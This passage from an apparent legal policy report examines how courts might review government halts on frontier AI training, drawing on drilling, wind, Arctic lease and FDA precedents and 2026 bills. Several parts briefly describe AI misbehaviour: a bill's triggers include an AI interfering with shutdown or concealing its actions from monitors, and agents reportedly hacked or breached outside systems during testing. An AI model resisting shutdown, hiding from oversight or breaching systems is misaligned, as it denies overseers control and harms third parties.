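An emergency can justify acting first and hearing objections later. That would probably protect the original halt, imposed just after a loss-of-control incident, but it wouldn't protect a refusal to lift it months later. The halt stays in force while the developer reads the evidence, so waiting another three weeks creates no new danger. Katsas accepted notice after the fact in Anthropic's case, but the urgency there was open to doubt. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months, as the company pointed out in a motion summarized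 in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The Anthropic dispute also shows why a chance to respond matters. Michael based his memo on the belief that the company could shut down Claude during an operation. Lin thought Anthropic could easily have corrected this mistake if the department had asked. An agency studying an unfamiliar model could make similar errors, and the developer's engineers may be best able to notice them.

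### Secret evidence

Due process doesn't guarantee a developer access to all the evidence, because courts let the government show classified evidence to the judge alone. This could matter a great deal for AI, because officials already use classified tests to measure models' hacking ability. If the agency in decision A relied on such a test, the developer might learn that its model had failed without learning how.

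The government has a reasonable argument for secrecy. Details of the test could reveal weaknesses in military networks, and developers could train their models to pass it without making them safer. But a developer can't fix a flaw the government won't describe, and a judge who hears only the government's explanation may not notice a badly designed test.

The agency can partly solve this problem by providing an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the evidence. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Treasury Department* (2012), the Ninth Circuit accepted that officials may freeze assets first and hear objections later. But it faulted them for then relying on classified evidence to designate a charity as a supporter of terrorism without taking any such step. For decision A, the agency might tell the developer in a summary that its model had broken into three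 of five simulated networks by guessing passwords, without identifying the networks. That would be enough for the developer's engineers to start work on the problem.

The Supreme Court avoided the issue in *TikTok* by deciding the case without the classified evidence the government had submitted, which TikTok's lawyers could not see. Justice Gorsuch wrote separately that he was pleased with that choice because secret evidence in court raises serious constitutional concerns.

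## How courts have treated halts in other industries

No court has decided whether a halt on frontier AI was lawful, but judges have reviewed halts on oil drilling, wind power, Arctic oil leasing and drug trials. Agencies lost most of the drilling and wind cases and won those over Arctic leasing and drug trials. Work did not always resume after an agency lost.

### Deepwater drilling after the 2010 oil spill

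On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico that lasted almost three months. On May 28, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended new deepwater drilling for six months. His order stopped work on 33 wells that companies were already drilling and froze applications for new ones. The Interior Department relied on regulations that let it suspend offshore work when the work threatens serious harm or while companies install safety equipment.

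Hornbeck, which runs supply ships for the rigs, sued in June along with other service companies. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar*, Judge Feldman (2010) blocked the moratorium with a preliminary injunction on June 22, 15 days after Hornbeck filed and while the well was still leaking. He found that Interior had not explained why one disaster justified stopping every other rig, and asked, "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" Interior's safety report was about BP's well and did not analyze the dangers of the other 33 rigs, most of which had passed an inspection since the explosion.

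Feldman found other gaps. Interior had applied the moratorium to water deeper than 500 feet, although its report discussed the added risks of drilling below 1,000 feet. Interior had not considered suspending each rig only until it met the new safety standards. It had written that seven experts had peer-reviewed its recommendations, but five of them objected publicly that they had never agreed to a blanket moratorium, which officials had added after the experts' final review.

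The injunction did not restart drilling. Salazar announced the same day that he would issue a new order, and an Interior official repeated this to drilling companies a week later. One executive took it as a signal not to spend money on restarting. On July 12 Salazar replaced the first moratorium with a second. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2010), the second moratorium covered the same rigs and had the same end date as the first. The main difference was the explanation, which went from a one-page memo to 22 pages, supported by more than 6,000 pages of new documents. Salazar lifted the second moratorium on October 12, before any court had decided whether the longer explanation was good enough.

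Feldman held Interior in contempt for its response to the injunction and awarded the companies about $530,000 in legal costs. An appeals court reversed him 2 to 1. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2013), Judge Southwick agreed that Interior had immediately tried to avoid the injunction's effect. But Feldman had faulted only Interior's explanation for the moratorium, and his order had not forbidden a new moratorium, even an identical one. Southwick added that it would have been "a very different case" if Feldman had ruled that Interior lacked the power to stop the drilling. Judge Elrod dissented, warning that the decision could encourage the government to find creative ways around court orders.

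Companies still needed permits after the moratorium ended. Before the spill, Interior had processed them in two weeks on average, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge to Salazar* (2011). By then, five applications involving rigs owned by the drilling company Ensco had waited between four and nine months. CNNMoney (2011) reported that Feldman acknowledged Interior was having difficulty with its new safety regulations, but on February 17, 2011, he ordered the department to grant or deny the five applications within 30 days.

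Interior approved the first of the disputed permits on February 28, more than eight months after Hornbeck's victory. It had repeatedly returned other applications for changes, sometimes after holding them for more than a month, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana in *Ensco Offshore Co. v. Salazar* (2011). An appeals court suspended the February order. In May, Feldman issued a final order on the six applications still pending. The government then settled with Ensco, and Feldman vacated the May order at both sides' request, according to the court's June 2011 ruling in *Ensco*.

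If an AI agency halted every developer because of an incident at one laboratory, it would have to answer Feldman's question about airplanes. The example statute would put the agency in a stronger position than Interior was in, because it expressly lets a single incident trigger a suspension of all training above the threshold. The agency should still explain why other developers' models are likely to have the same weakness, for instance because they use the same training method.

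### The pause on wind power permits

On January 20, 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to stop approving wind projects until they had completed a broad assessment of federal wind leasing and permitting. Seventeen states, the District of Columbia and a trade group sued. Judge Patti Saris vacated the pause in *New York v. Trump* on December 8, 2025.

The agencies' entire record was the President's memo and an Interior order implementing it. They argued that they didn't need their own reasons because they were only following his instructions. Saris answered that this defense might work where a statute requires an agency to follow the President's rules, as the passport statute does, but no statute required this for wind permits. The example statute also gives the decision to the agency, so a White House instruction to keep an AI halt in place would not be a sufficient reason to refuse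 a developer's application.

Saris also ruled that the pause violated the APA's requirement to decide applications within a reasonable time. After more than ten months, the agencies could not say when the assessment would end and had little to report besides planning meetings. This was an easier case than an ordinary claim of unreasonable delay because the plaintiffs challenged a policy of deciding no applications, rather than slow work on one. Saris expressed no view on whether the agencies should grant any particular permit.

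The states based their standing partly on lost tax revenue and lower returns on their investments in wind energy. The trade group's members included suppliers as well as developers, and Hornbeck was itself a supplier. Companies that build data centers, or states that expected to tax those centers, could likewise sue over a long halt on AI training, even if AI developers preferred to negotiate.

The government dropped its appeal in June 2026 (Farah and Clark, 2026, *States claim victory as Trump admin ends wind court fight*). By then the pause had damaged some projects. Atlantic Shores, a developer with a project planned for New Jersey, had cut staff and ended contracts. In August a court let the government reconsider that project's construction permits (Zhang, 2026, *Trump admin to reconsider permits for Atlantic Shores wind project*).

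Developers of projects on land instead complained that the Defense Department had stopped finishing its reviews of whether tall structures such as wind turbines threaten national security. The department must do these reviews (opinion in *Renewable NW v. Hegseth*, Earthjustice). On August 6, 2026, a judge in Oregon ordered it to complete them (Tamborrino, 2026, *Judge orders Pentagon to restart stalled wind project reviews*), finding that it had probably missed its deadlines (Law360, *Ore. Judge Says DOD Wind Project Blockage Was Unlawful*). An AI developer could similarly defeat one agency's halt and then have to wait on another agency, for example for an export license.

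### Stop-work orders on wind farms under construction

The Trump administration also halted wind farms that developers had nearly finished. In August 2025 the Interior Department stopped work on Revolution Wind, a 65-turbine project off Rhode Island and Connecticut, partly on national security grounds. The developer asked for an injunction on September 5 and got one on September 22, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Revolution Wind, LLC v. Burgum*. Judge Royce Lamberth rejected the security claim as the height of "arbitrary and capricious action," E&E News' *Judge reverses Trump order halting Revolution Wind* reported.

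On December 22 Interior suspended Revolution Wind again, along with four other projects, this time for 90 days. Jones Day's *Offshore Wind Projects Find Success in U.S. Courts* (2026) explains that Interior relied on a regulation allowing suspensions of that length and on new classified information from the Defense Department. In court the government argued that the turbines could interfere with radar, according to The Maritime Executive's *Revolution Wind Receives Court Injunction Against Trump's Stop Work Order*. All five developers sued and had injunctions by February 2, 2026.

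The judges avoided revealing the classified information, but they could see that the orders did not fit the alleged danger. As Troutman Pepper Locke's *Five for Five* explains, the risk supposedly came from operating the turbines, yet the government stopped construction and let finished turbines keep running. Judge Murphy, who heard the Vineyard Wind case, called this "irrational." Several judges also noted that Interior had waited a month after the Defense Department's briefing to act, and that officials would not discuss ways to reduce the interference.

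Lamberth wrote that the security reason "may be pretextual," according to The New Bedford Light's *Federal judge allows Revolution Wind to resume construction off R.I. coast*. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum had criticized offshore wind in interviews for its cost and its effects on wildlife, Mondaq's *Court Lifts Stop Work Orders for Three Paused Offshore Wind Projects* reported.

Delay would have been very expensive for these developers. Revolution Wind was almost 90% complete, according to Saving Seafood (2026), and Empire Wind, off New York, was about 60% complete. The National Wildlife Federation reported that a court denied Coastal Virginia Offshore Wind an emergency order in December but granted it an injunction on January 16, and that all five projects could resume. These rulings were preliminary. As Saunders explains in *Empire Wind Back on Track*, Empire Wind's injunction let construction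 continue while the judge considered whether the halt was lawful.

The wind farm rulings are useful to an AI developer challenging a halt based on secret evidence, because a judge may be able to see that the halt does little to reduce a classified danger without assessing the danger itself. An agency would be open to the same criticism if it stopped new training because hackers were misusing released models, but left those models on the market without explaining why.

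### Oil leases in the Arctic refuge

Interior successfully defended a much longer halt in Alaska. In 2017 Congress ordered it to set up an oil leasing program in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge and hold two lease sales, the first by December 2021 and the second by December 2024. Interior held the first sale on January 6, 2021. Two weeks later President Biden took office and ordered a temporary moratorium. In June Interior suspended all nine leases while it redid the environmental review.

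An Alaska state agency that held seven of the leases sued. In *Alaska Industrial Development and Export Authority v. Biden* (FindLaw), Judge Sharon Gleason upheld the moratorium in August 2023, more than two years after it began. Congress had incorporated an older oil leasing law that expressly lets Interior suspend operations on any lease. Congress had set deadlines only for the two lease sales, so they did not prevent a pause in the work that followed.

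Interior had previously defended the same environmental review in court, but Gleason found that it had acknowledged its change of position and given good reasons for it. Interior had identified specific legal errors in the review, including a failure to consider options with less surface development. An appeals court had also found a similar review of another drilling project inadequate in December 2020, because officials had left out greenhouse gas emissions from foreign oil consumption. Gleason accepted that political motives might have played a part, but judged Interior on the reasons it gave.

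Gleason put particular weight on the moratorium being temporary and narrow. It had a "finite, even if inexact, endpoint," because Interior had published a schedule for the new review, although the draft had been delayed by about three months. The halt affected only three leaseholders, so she also rejected a major questions argument. No work on the leases had begun, and the state agency had turned down a chance to cancel them and get its money back.

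The outcome depended heavily on the statute. In *Louisiana v. Biden*, another federal judge had ruled against a pause on new oil leasing. Gleason distinguished that case because the offshore law at issue set out steps for changing a leasing plan, and Interior had skipped them. She found more persuasive a Wyoming ruling that let Interior postpone quarterly lease sales while it corrected its environmental reviews.

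Oil work did not resume after her decision. About a month later, in September 2023, Interior cancelled the state agency's seven leases. Gleason ruled in March 2025 that Interior could not cancel them without first going to court, and the Trump administration later moved to restore them. An AI developer could cite this history to argue that a judge should ask for evidence of progress before accepting that a halt is temporary. The original ruling would help an agency that let training resume, then found a serious error in its own safety review and suspended permission while it corrected the error.

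### Drug trials and demands for more safety data

The FDA can stop a trial of an experimental drug with an order called a clinical hold. Its regulations require specific grounds, such as an unreasonable risk to participants or too little information to assess the risk, so the agency doesn't have to show that the drug is dangerous. It must specify the basis for the hold, and if the company asks it to lift the hold and submits supporting information, it must answer in writing within 30 days.

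*Vanda Pharmaceuticals v. FDA* (2020) was about tradipitant, a drug for a stomach disorder. Vanda wanted to let patients take it for a year. The FDA allowed treatment for up to 12 weeks but put longer treatment on hold until the company had tested the drug for nine months in a non-rodent animal, normally a dog. Vanda had already run a three-month study in dogs and a six-month study in rats, and it argued that a longer study was scientifically unnecessary and would mean killing more dogs.

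A federal judge in Washington upheld the FDA's hold on longer trials of Vanda's drug. Vanda argued that the FDA was treating its nonbinding guidance on animal tests as a fixed rule. The judge deferred to the agency, finding that it had given scientific reasons for applying the guidance to this drug, including that some toxic effects appear only after longer exposure. Vanda could continue shorter trials.

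After losing its earlier case in court, Vanda kept contesting the FDA's demands for animal data. In October 2025 the two sides agreed that the agency would reexamine a similar limit on long-term trials of tradipitant for motion sickness. The FDA lifted that limit in December and approved the drug for that use later that month. Vanda got this result through negotiation, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

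*Vanda* is the most useful of the four precedents for the agency in decision A, the refusal to let a developer resume training. If the agency's experts can name a missing test and explain what it might reveal, a judge may well let the agency require it even though the existing tests found nothing alarming. The developer could reply that the drug law expressly makes missing safety data a ground for a hold, but the example statute has much the same effect because it requires a finding that the risk is acceptably low.

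### What seems to separate the halts that survived

| Halt | Legal power | Reason given | Length | Ruling | Did the work resume? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepwater drilling, 2010 | Regulations on serious harm and safety equipment | The Deepwater Horizon disaster | About four and a half months, under two orders | Injunction against the first order, no ruling on the second | Slowly, with the first disputed permit in February 2011 |
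| Wind permits, 2025 | No statute requiring a pause | The President's order for an assessment | More than ten months, no end date | Vacated | Unevenly, because some projects faced other federal obstacles |
| Five wind farms, 2025–26 | Regulation on offshore suspensions | Classified security information | 90 days planned, three to six weeks in practice | Injunctions for all five | All five could resume construction |
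| Arctic refuge leases, from 2021 | Statutory power to suspend leases | Legal errors in the environmental review | More than two years at the time of the ruling | Upheld | No, Interior cancelled the leases a month later |
| Long-term treatment in Vanda's trial | Clinical hold power | Missing animal data | Until the company supplied the data | Upheld | Only shorter trials continued |

The table can't show how often agencies win, because it covers only prominent disputes that went to court, and companies often comply with a halt or negotiate its end. Most of the cases concern federal energy policy, and Feldman made most of the drilling rulings. The rulings also came at different stages. The judges who blocked the first drilling moratorium and the wind farm orders decided only who would probably win, while the wind permit, Arctic and drug rulings were final decisions by the trial court.

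Specific evidence seems to matter most. The FDA could name the study it wanted, and Interior could point to particular errors in its Arctic review. The 2010 moratorium rested on evidence about one well, and the wind permit pause had almost no evidence behind it. Officials had some evidence for the wind farm orders, but it was not enough because stopping construction did not address the danger they described.

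A time limit seems to have mattered less to judges than clear conditions for ending the halt. They blocked a six-month halt and five 90-day halts, but upheld one that had already lasted two years. Vanda knew which study would end the hold, and Interior had published steps for completing its Arctic review. The wind permit pause was also supposed to end after an assessment, but it was unclear when or how the agencies would finish it.

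Halts on work already under way were harder to defend. Developers had spent heavily on the wind farms. The drilling moratorium was costing service companies contracts, and Ensco sent one rig to French Guiana. In the Arctic, nobody had started work and the leaseholders could get refunds. An AI developer would have a stronger case for an injunction if the agency stopped a training run halfway through than if the developer had only drawn up plans. But heavy spending won't be enough if the agency's reasons are strong, because courts usually consider both the harm and who is likely to win.

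In several of these cases, the agency may have won simply because Congress had given it a suitable power. Gleason could cite an express power to suspend leases, and the FDA could cite a detailed law on clinical holds. But Interior had a regulation on dangerous drilling in 2010 and still lost, so a suitable power is probably necessary but not sufficient.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Officials in these industries had much more evidence than an AI agency would have. Drug regulators have long experience of what animal tests can and can't reveal. Engineers can inspect a rig's safety equipment, and wind developers had dealt with radar interference before. There may be no recognized equivalent of a nine-month drug test in dogs for an AI model that nobody has trained yet.

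A forecast based on other companies' models could hurt the agency, because it may resemble Salazar's generalization from one rig to all rigs. It could also help, since judges defer more to predictions at the limits of scientific knowledge.

Frontier AI could also do far more harm than the activities halted in these cases. The Deepwater Horizon disaster killed 11 people and fouled thousands of square miles of sea, and Feldman still found that the public interest in jobs and energy supplies favored an injunction. A clinical hold mainly protects the people who volunteer for a trial. A loss-of-control incident with a more capable model might kill many more people, most of whom had no connection with the developer. Judges may therefore be more reluctant to let training resume before reaching a final decision, but a developer would object that an agency could defend almost any halt by describing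 a large enough disaster. A judge would find no guidance in the four sets of cases on how much weight to give an enormous harm whose probability nobody can estimate.

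## What a court victory delivers, and how soon

The effect of a court victory depends first on which decision the developer challenged. If it defeats the original halt, it can usually start training at once. If it defeats only the agency's refusal to lift the halt, the halt normally stays in force while the agency reconsiders the application.

### What a judge can order

A judge who rules for the developer has several orders to choose from:

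- Vacatur cancels the agency's decision, which then has no legal effect.
- Remand without vacatur sends the decision back for a better explanation but leaves it in force meanwhile.
- A declaration states what the law means, for instance that "acceptably low" does not mean zero risk, without ordering the agency to do anything.
- An order to decide gives the agency a deadline for answering an application but does not dictate the answer.

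Vacatur is the ordinary remedy under the APA, and the developer needs to prove only that the decision was unlawful, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025). An injunction, which orders officials to do something or stop doing it, is harder to get because the developer must also show that no other remedy can cure its harm and that the injunction would serve the public interest. The APA does not provide for money damages, as the Congressional Research Service notes, so a developer that wins after a year gets no compensation under that law for the lost year.

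Suppose the agency suspended all large training runs in January and refused a developer's application in September. If a judge vacates the January order, the halt law no longer forbids the developer to train. If the judge vacates only the September refusal, the suspension stays in force and the application goes back to the agency, which may take months and then refuse again. A judge could order the agency to approve the application only in unusual cases, such as when the agency had formally found the risk acceptably low and refused anyway.

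Cancelling a refusal helps an applicant more when the agency tolerates the activity while it considers the application. In 2021 a federal appeals court suspended one of the FDA's refusals in the e-cigarette dispute, which helped the company because the FDA had largely tolerated sales of such products while applications were pending. Under the example statute, nobody may train above the threshold while an application is pending, so cancelling a refusal would not by itself allow a developer to start.

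A developer would therefore want to challenge the January order as well. The default deadline for suing the federal government is six years, but Congress often sets a shorter one. The D.C. Circuit explained that Anthropic had 60 days to challenge its exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain under section 4713. If a halt law had the same deadline, a developer that spent the first two months negotiating could challenge only the refusal.

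A developer might win its challenge to the halt and still be bound by it. In *Allied-Signal v. NRC* (1993), the D.C. Circuit said that the choice between vacatur and remand without vacatur depends on how serious the agency's error is and how much disruption vacatur would cause. If the agency had the power to impose the halt but explained it badly, a judge might keep the halt in place for 60 days while officials wrote a better explanation. Lower courts generally accept remand without vacatur in limited circumstances, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on it, and a developer would point out that under section 706 a court "shall" set aside unlawful action. If the agency had no power to order the halt, a better explanation could not help, and the judge would almost certainly vacate the halt.

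Remand without vacatur would do almost nothing for the safety group and the state that oppose decision B, the grant of permission, because the developer could finish its training run before the agency finished its new explanation.

### Interim relief

Because a full case can outlast a halt, a developer will usually begin by asking for interim relief. The Supreme Court set the test for a preliminary injunction in *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), a case about the Navy's use of sonar near whales. The plaintiff must show that:

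- it is likely to win;
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction;
- the balance of hardships favors it;
- an injunction is in the public interest.

In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), the Court applied much the same factors to a stay, which suspends a decision instead of ordering someone to act. When the government is the opposing party, judges treat its interests and the public's as a single factor.

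Section 705 of the APA lets a court "postpone the effective date of an agency action" or preserve rights until the case ends. In *VAM v. USCIS* (2026), a federal judge in Massachusetts applied the preliminary injunction test to requests under this section. ECRA's exemption from the APA also covers section 705, so anyone challenging an export order would need an ordinary injunction based on a constitutional or ultra vires claim.

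Section 705 is much more useful against a halt than against a refusal. If a judge suspends the halt, the developer can train for the time being. Suspending a refusal only makes the application pending again, so in decision A the developer would need an injunction ordering the agency to allow training before the court's final decision. Many courts require an especially clear case for such an order.

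Anthropic's two lawsuits against the Pentagon led to opposite interim rulings within two weeks. Judge Lin granted the company a preliminary injunction in San Francisco on March 26, 2026, and the D.C. Circuit refused a stay on April 8, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. The appeals judges did not consider who was likely to win. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer irreparable harm, because it could not recover lost business from the government even if it won. Anthropic claimed it could lose billions of dollars in revenue, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported. But the D.C. Circuit called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and gave more weight to the military's freedom to choose its AI suppliers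 during a conflict.

### Balancing the harms in decision A

Suppose the refusal costs the developer $100 million a month in idle equipment and lost business. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning would make this loss irreparable, because the developer can't recover it later. It may also fall behind foreign competitors that the halt does not bind. It is less likely to fall behind American rivals, because the halt stops them too.

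The agency would answer that wrongly leaving the halt in place for six months would delay the developer and cost it $600 million, while wrongly allowing training could create a dangerous model. An appeals court could reverse the judge's order, but that would not help if the model had escaped or someone had copied its weights. Interim relief is supposed to prevent irreversible harm while a case is pending, and here it could cause such harm.

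This is a strong argument, but if courts always accepted it, no developer could get interim relief, however poor the agency's reasons. Judges have not treated danger as decisive in other industries. Judge Feldman, for example, blocked the drilling moratorium while the damaged well was still leaking. A court would want to know how likely the harm was and what the agency based its assessment on.

A developer could improve its chances by asking for less than full permission. It might ask to run only the first tenth of the training and then stop for tests, or offer to keep the weights on an isolated system until the judge ruled. Such an order would save some time at a lower risk, if the early stage was in fact safer. Without such a compromise, most judges would probably refuse to let training start unless the agency had given almost no reasons for its decision.

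Courts might offer a faster schedule instead of a stay. When the D.C. Circuit refused Anthropic's request for a stay, it agreed to speed up the case and set oral argument for less than six weeks later.

### Suspending decision B

A safety group or state that could show standing would be asking for something simpler, because the halt continues if a judge postpones the effect of the decision to lift it. These challengers could argue that the possible harm is irreversible and that a two-week suspension would set the developer back little by comparison. A judge might grant a suspension that short just to have time to read the evidence.

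A longer suspension would be hard to win. The challengers would have to show that serious harm was likely, not merely possible, even though the agency had just found the risk acceptably low. The judge would have to doubt that scientific finding, and courts usually defer to agencies on scientific questions. In *Winter*, the Supreme Court decided that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the possible harm to whales. The challengers could try to distinguish a company's training run from a naval exercise, although the government might say that national security depends on the training run.

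### Whether one victory frees every developer

In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court limited injunctions to what is necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. If one of ten halted developers won an injunction, the other nine would normally remain under the halt.

Sohoni (2026) lists several routes to broader relief that the Court left open, including class actions and remedies under the APA. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) found 16 cases with new nationwide injunctions in the year after the ruling, compared with 34 in roughly five months before it. Several lower courts have refused to extend *CASA* to APA cases. One held that judges can still vacate or suspend an agency's decision for everyone, according to Crowell & Moring's *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief*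 (2026).

The law is less settled for interim orders. Justice Kavanaugh wrote in *CASA* that judges can still set aside new agency rules under section 706, but Dlugoleski (2026) points out that none of the justices mentioned section 705, which covers stays. An article in Just Security argues that a stay should reach as far as vacatur, partly because Congress put sections 705 and 706 side by side in the 1946 act.

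The Supreme Court may soon have to decide whether the APA lets judges vacate agency rules universally. The Trump administration has asked it to rule on the question, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*. The Justice Department wants courts to generally limit relief to the parties in a lawsuit, IBTimes UK's *Trump Asks Supreme Court To 'Return the Lower Courts to Their Proper Role'* (2026) reported. When the government made a similar argument in 2022, Chief Justice Roberts called it "fairly radical" and joked that D.C. Circuit judges vacate regulations "five times before breakfast." Justice Gorsuch was more receptive, and the government has a better argument since *CASA*.

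This dispute hardly affects decision A, which concerns one company's application, but it could matter a lot for a general halt. If courts could lift the halt only for the developers that sued, every frontier company would have a reason to sue, because a rival with its own court order could train while the others waited. Large companies can afford to sue more easily than university laboratories.

The Congressional Research Service also describes a worry that the government might choose not to appeal a narrow loss, exempt the winner and keep enforcing the policy against everyone else. That approach would make little sense for an AI halt, since one developer training a dangerous model may be enough to cause a disaster.

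Relief limited to the plaintiff would not work for decision B, because the permission applies to the developer and a judge can protect the safety group or the state only by cancelling that permission. Kavanaugh defended full vacatur on this ground in *Corner Post* (2024). A commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation otherwise argues for relief limited to the parties, but accepts vacatur where an unregulated plaintiff needs it.

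### How quickly courts have ruled

The times below run from the government's decision, or its first announcement, to the court's ruling.

| Ruling | Time taken | Who won |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction against the first drilling moratorium, 2010 | 25 days | Companies |
| Interim ruling on Anthropic in San Francisco, 2026 | 27 days | Anthropic |
| Interim ruling on Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, 2026 | 36 days | Government |
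| Injunctions for all five wind farms, 2026 | Up to 42 days | Developers |
| Final ruling on Anthropic in San Francisco, 2026 | About six months | Anthropic, on almost every claim |
| D.C. Circuit's decision on Anthropic, 2026 | 206 days | Government |
| Vacatur of the wind permit pause, 2025 | 322 days | States and a trade group |
| Ruling on the Arctic lease moratorium, 2023 | More than two years | Government |

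The June 2026 order lasted 18 days, shorter than any of these waits. Judges can be quicker once someone asks them to act. Hornbeck got its injunction against the drilling moratorium 15 days after filing, and Revolution Wind got its first one 17 days after requesting it. If Anthropic had sued on the night of the June order and a judge had moved at the same speed, the ruling would have come between June 27 and June 29, one to three days before the Commerce Department withdrew the order on June 30.

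A six-month halt would leave enough time for an interim ruling but perhaps not for a final one. In Anthropic's D.C. Circuit case, 129 days passed between the argument and the decision, even though the judges had agreed to expedite the case. Anthropic has since asked for a rehearing, so that decision may not be final.

An early victory may also be brief or slow to take effect. Lin's injunction took effect on April 2, after a seven-day delay, according to the law firm Jones Walker. In *New York Times Company v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), a dispute over journalists' access to the Pentagon, a lower court issued an order on April 9, and a D.C. Circuit panel suspended part of it 18 days later. A developer whose injunction could be suspended that quickly could not count on finishing a three-month training run, and might decide not to start one.

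### From a lawsuit to resumed training

Litigation can decide when development resumes only if a developer sues, a court can hear the case, the court acts before the halt ends, its order permits training, and the agency does not reimpose the halt with better reasons. Each of these conditions has been a problem in a real dispute. The percentages in the table are made up for illustration. They assume a halt of about a year under the example statute, and each one assumes that the conditions above it hold.

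| Condition | Dispute that illustrates the difficulty | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|---|
| A developer sues | June 2026 order: Anthropic negotiated instead | 70% |
| The court may hear the case | FedEx's export control case: no ordinary APA review | 80% |
| The court acts before the halt ends | Legion's case: the order ended a week after filing | 60% |
| The order permits training | Arctic leases: the leaseholder lost | 25% |
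| The agency does not reimpose the halt | Deepwater drilling: a second moratorium followed | 50% |

The probability that all five hold is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.5, or about 4%. Doubling the lowest figure, from 25% to 50%, would raise the result only to about 8%.

The figures are more realistic for some halts than for others. A developer is more likely to sue if the halt is long and the developer has no technical fix to offer the agency. It would usually get a hearing under the APA, but the 80% would be far too high for an order under ECRA. The timing figure would be close to zero for a halt of two or three weeks and much higher for one of several years.

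A court order permitting training is the least likely outcome because the developer must both win and get the right remedy. Agencies usually win disputes over their reasoning, and a developer that overturns only a refusal to lift the halt is still bound by it. Anthropic's victory in San Francisco was incomplete because the Pentagon's other exclusion remained in force. Whether the agency can reimpose a halt after losing depends mostly on whether it lacked the power to impose one or only explained its decision badly.

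An average of this kind also hides large differences between halts. A badly reasoned order makes a developer more willing to sue, a judge more willing to act early and the agency less able to try again. All five conditions held for the wind farm developers in early 2026, when the government's orders did not fit the danger it described, but Revolution Wind still had to win two injunctions.

### Effects of lawsuits without a ruling

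A lawsuit, or the threat of one, can shorten a halt even if no judge rules. An agency that doubts it would win may make a deal rather than risk a precedent that limits its power. The Commerce Department partly lifted its June order three days after Legion sued, but that is weak evidence that the lawsuit helped, since Anthropic was already negotiating.

Open conflict with an agency can also hurt a developer. When the D.C. Circuit refused Anthropic's request for a stay, it noted that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the Pentagon's statements about the dispute "completely false." The judges took this as a sign that the relationship had deteriorated, which made them less willing to prolong it. A halted developer may need the agency's staff to test its model and agree on safeguards, even though it does not need the agency as a customer.

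Officials who expect a lawsuit have a reason to explain their decisions more carefully. Interior, for example, explained its drilling moratorium far more fully after its first defeat in court. Officials may also choose a narrower halt, such as one on a single training method instead of all large runs, because it is easier to justify. These habits probably improve most decisions, but they could delay an urgent halt by days or weeks. Officials could also be tempted to ask for a "voluntary" pause, which a court may be unable to review.

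A lawsuit can also prolong a halt. Experts who could be testing the developer's model may have to help government lawyers prepare the case instead. Those lawyers may advise the agency against allowing partial resumption if it would look like an admission that the refusal was wrong. The developer may spend a year in court and win only a new decision on its application. If it loses, the precedent may help the agency defend its next halt. Opponents of resumption can prolong the halt more directly by persuading a court to suspend the decision to lift it.

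When the agency refuses but names a test that might change its mind, as it did in the ten-page letter, a developer would often do better to run that test and apply again. The developer could sue over the refusal at the same time, but the agency might well answer the new application before the court rules.

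## Judicial review in bills that would authorize an AI halt

Congress can settle much of a future lawsuit when it drafts a halt law. It can make a halt expire automatically or last until an official ends it, and it can let a judge intervene on the first day or only after several weeks. Four bills from 2026 that would halt some part of AI development differ widely on both choices.

None of these bills had become law by early December. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September (Lau, Frame et al., 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Voluntary steps came faster, with OpenAI pausing training of its most capable models and AI executives signing a safety accord with President Trump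 that same month. Disputes between committees were still holding up legislation in late November (Faisal, 2026, *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*). Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Lieu unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) after an autonomous hack by an OpenAI model, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security may issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Any of these would count:

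- interference with a lawful instruction to shut an AI system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario.

These are all past events, so a judge could check whether one had happened without predicting anything. The most likely dispute would be over an exclusion for "red-teaming or other structured testing." Lau and colleagues describe incidents in which AI agents breached outside systems, including government websites, while companies were testing them. A developer would argue that such a breach was part of a test. The Secretary would answer that the test ended when the agent got out, and would probably have the better argument, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled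 environment. The judge would decide this question without deferring to the department.

A company under an order has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused, so the company can't be left waiting indefinitely, as the developer in the example statute could. The company has 60 days from the date of the order to ask the D.C. Circuit to review it.

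The 48-hour limit could hurt the company in court, because a safety test it finishes in the third week might come too late to enter the administrative record.

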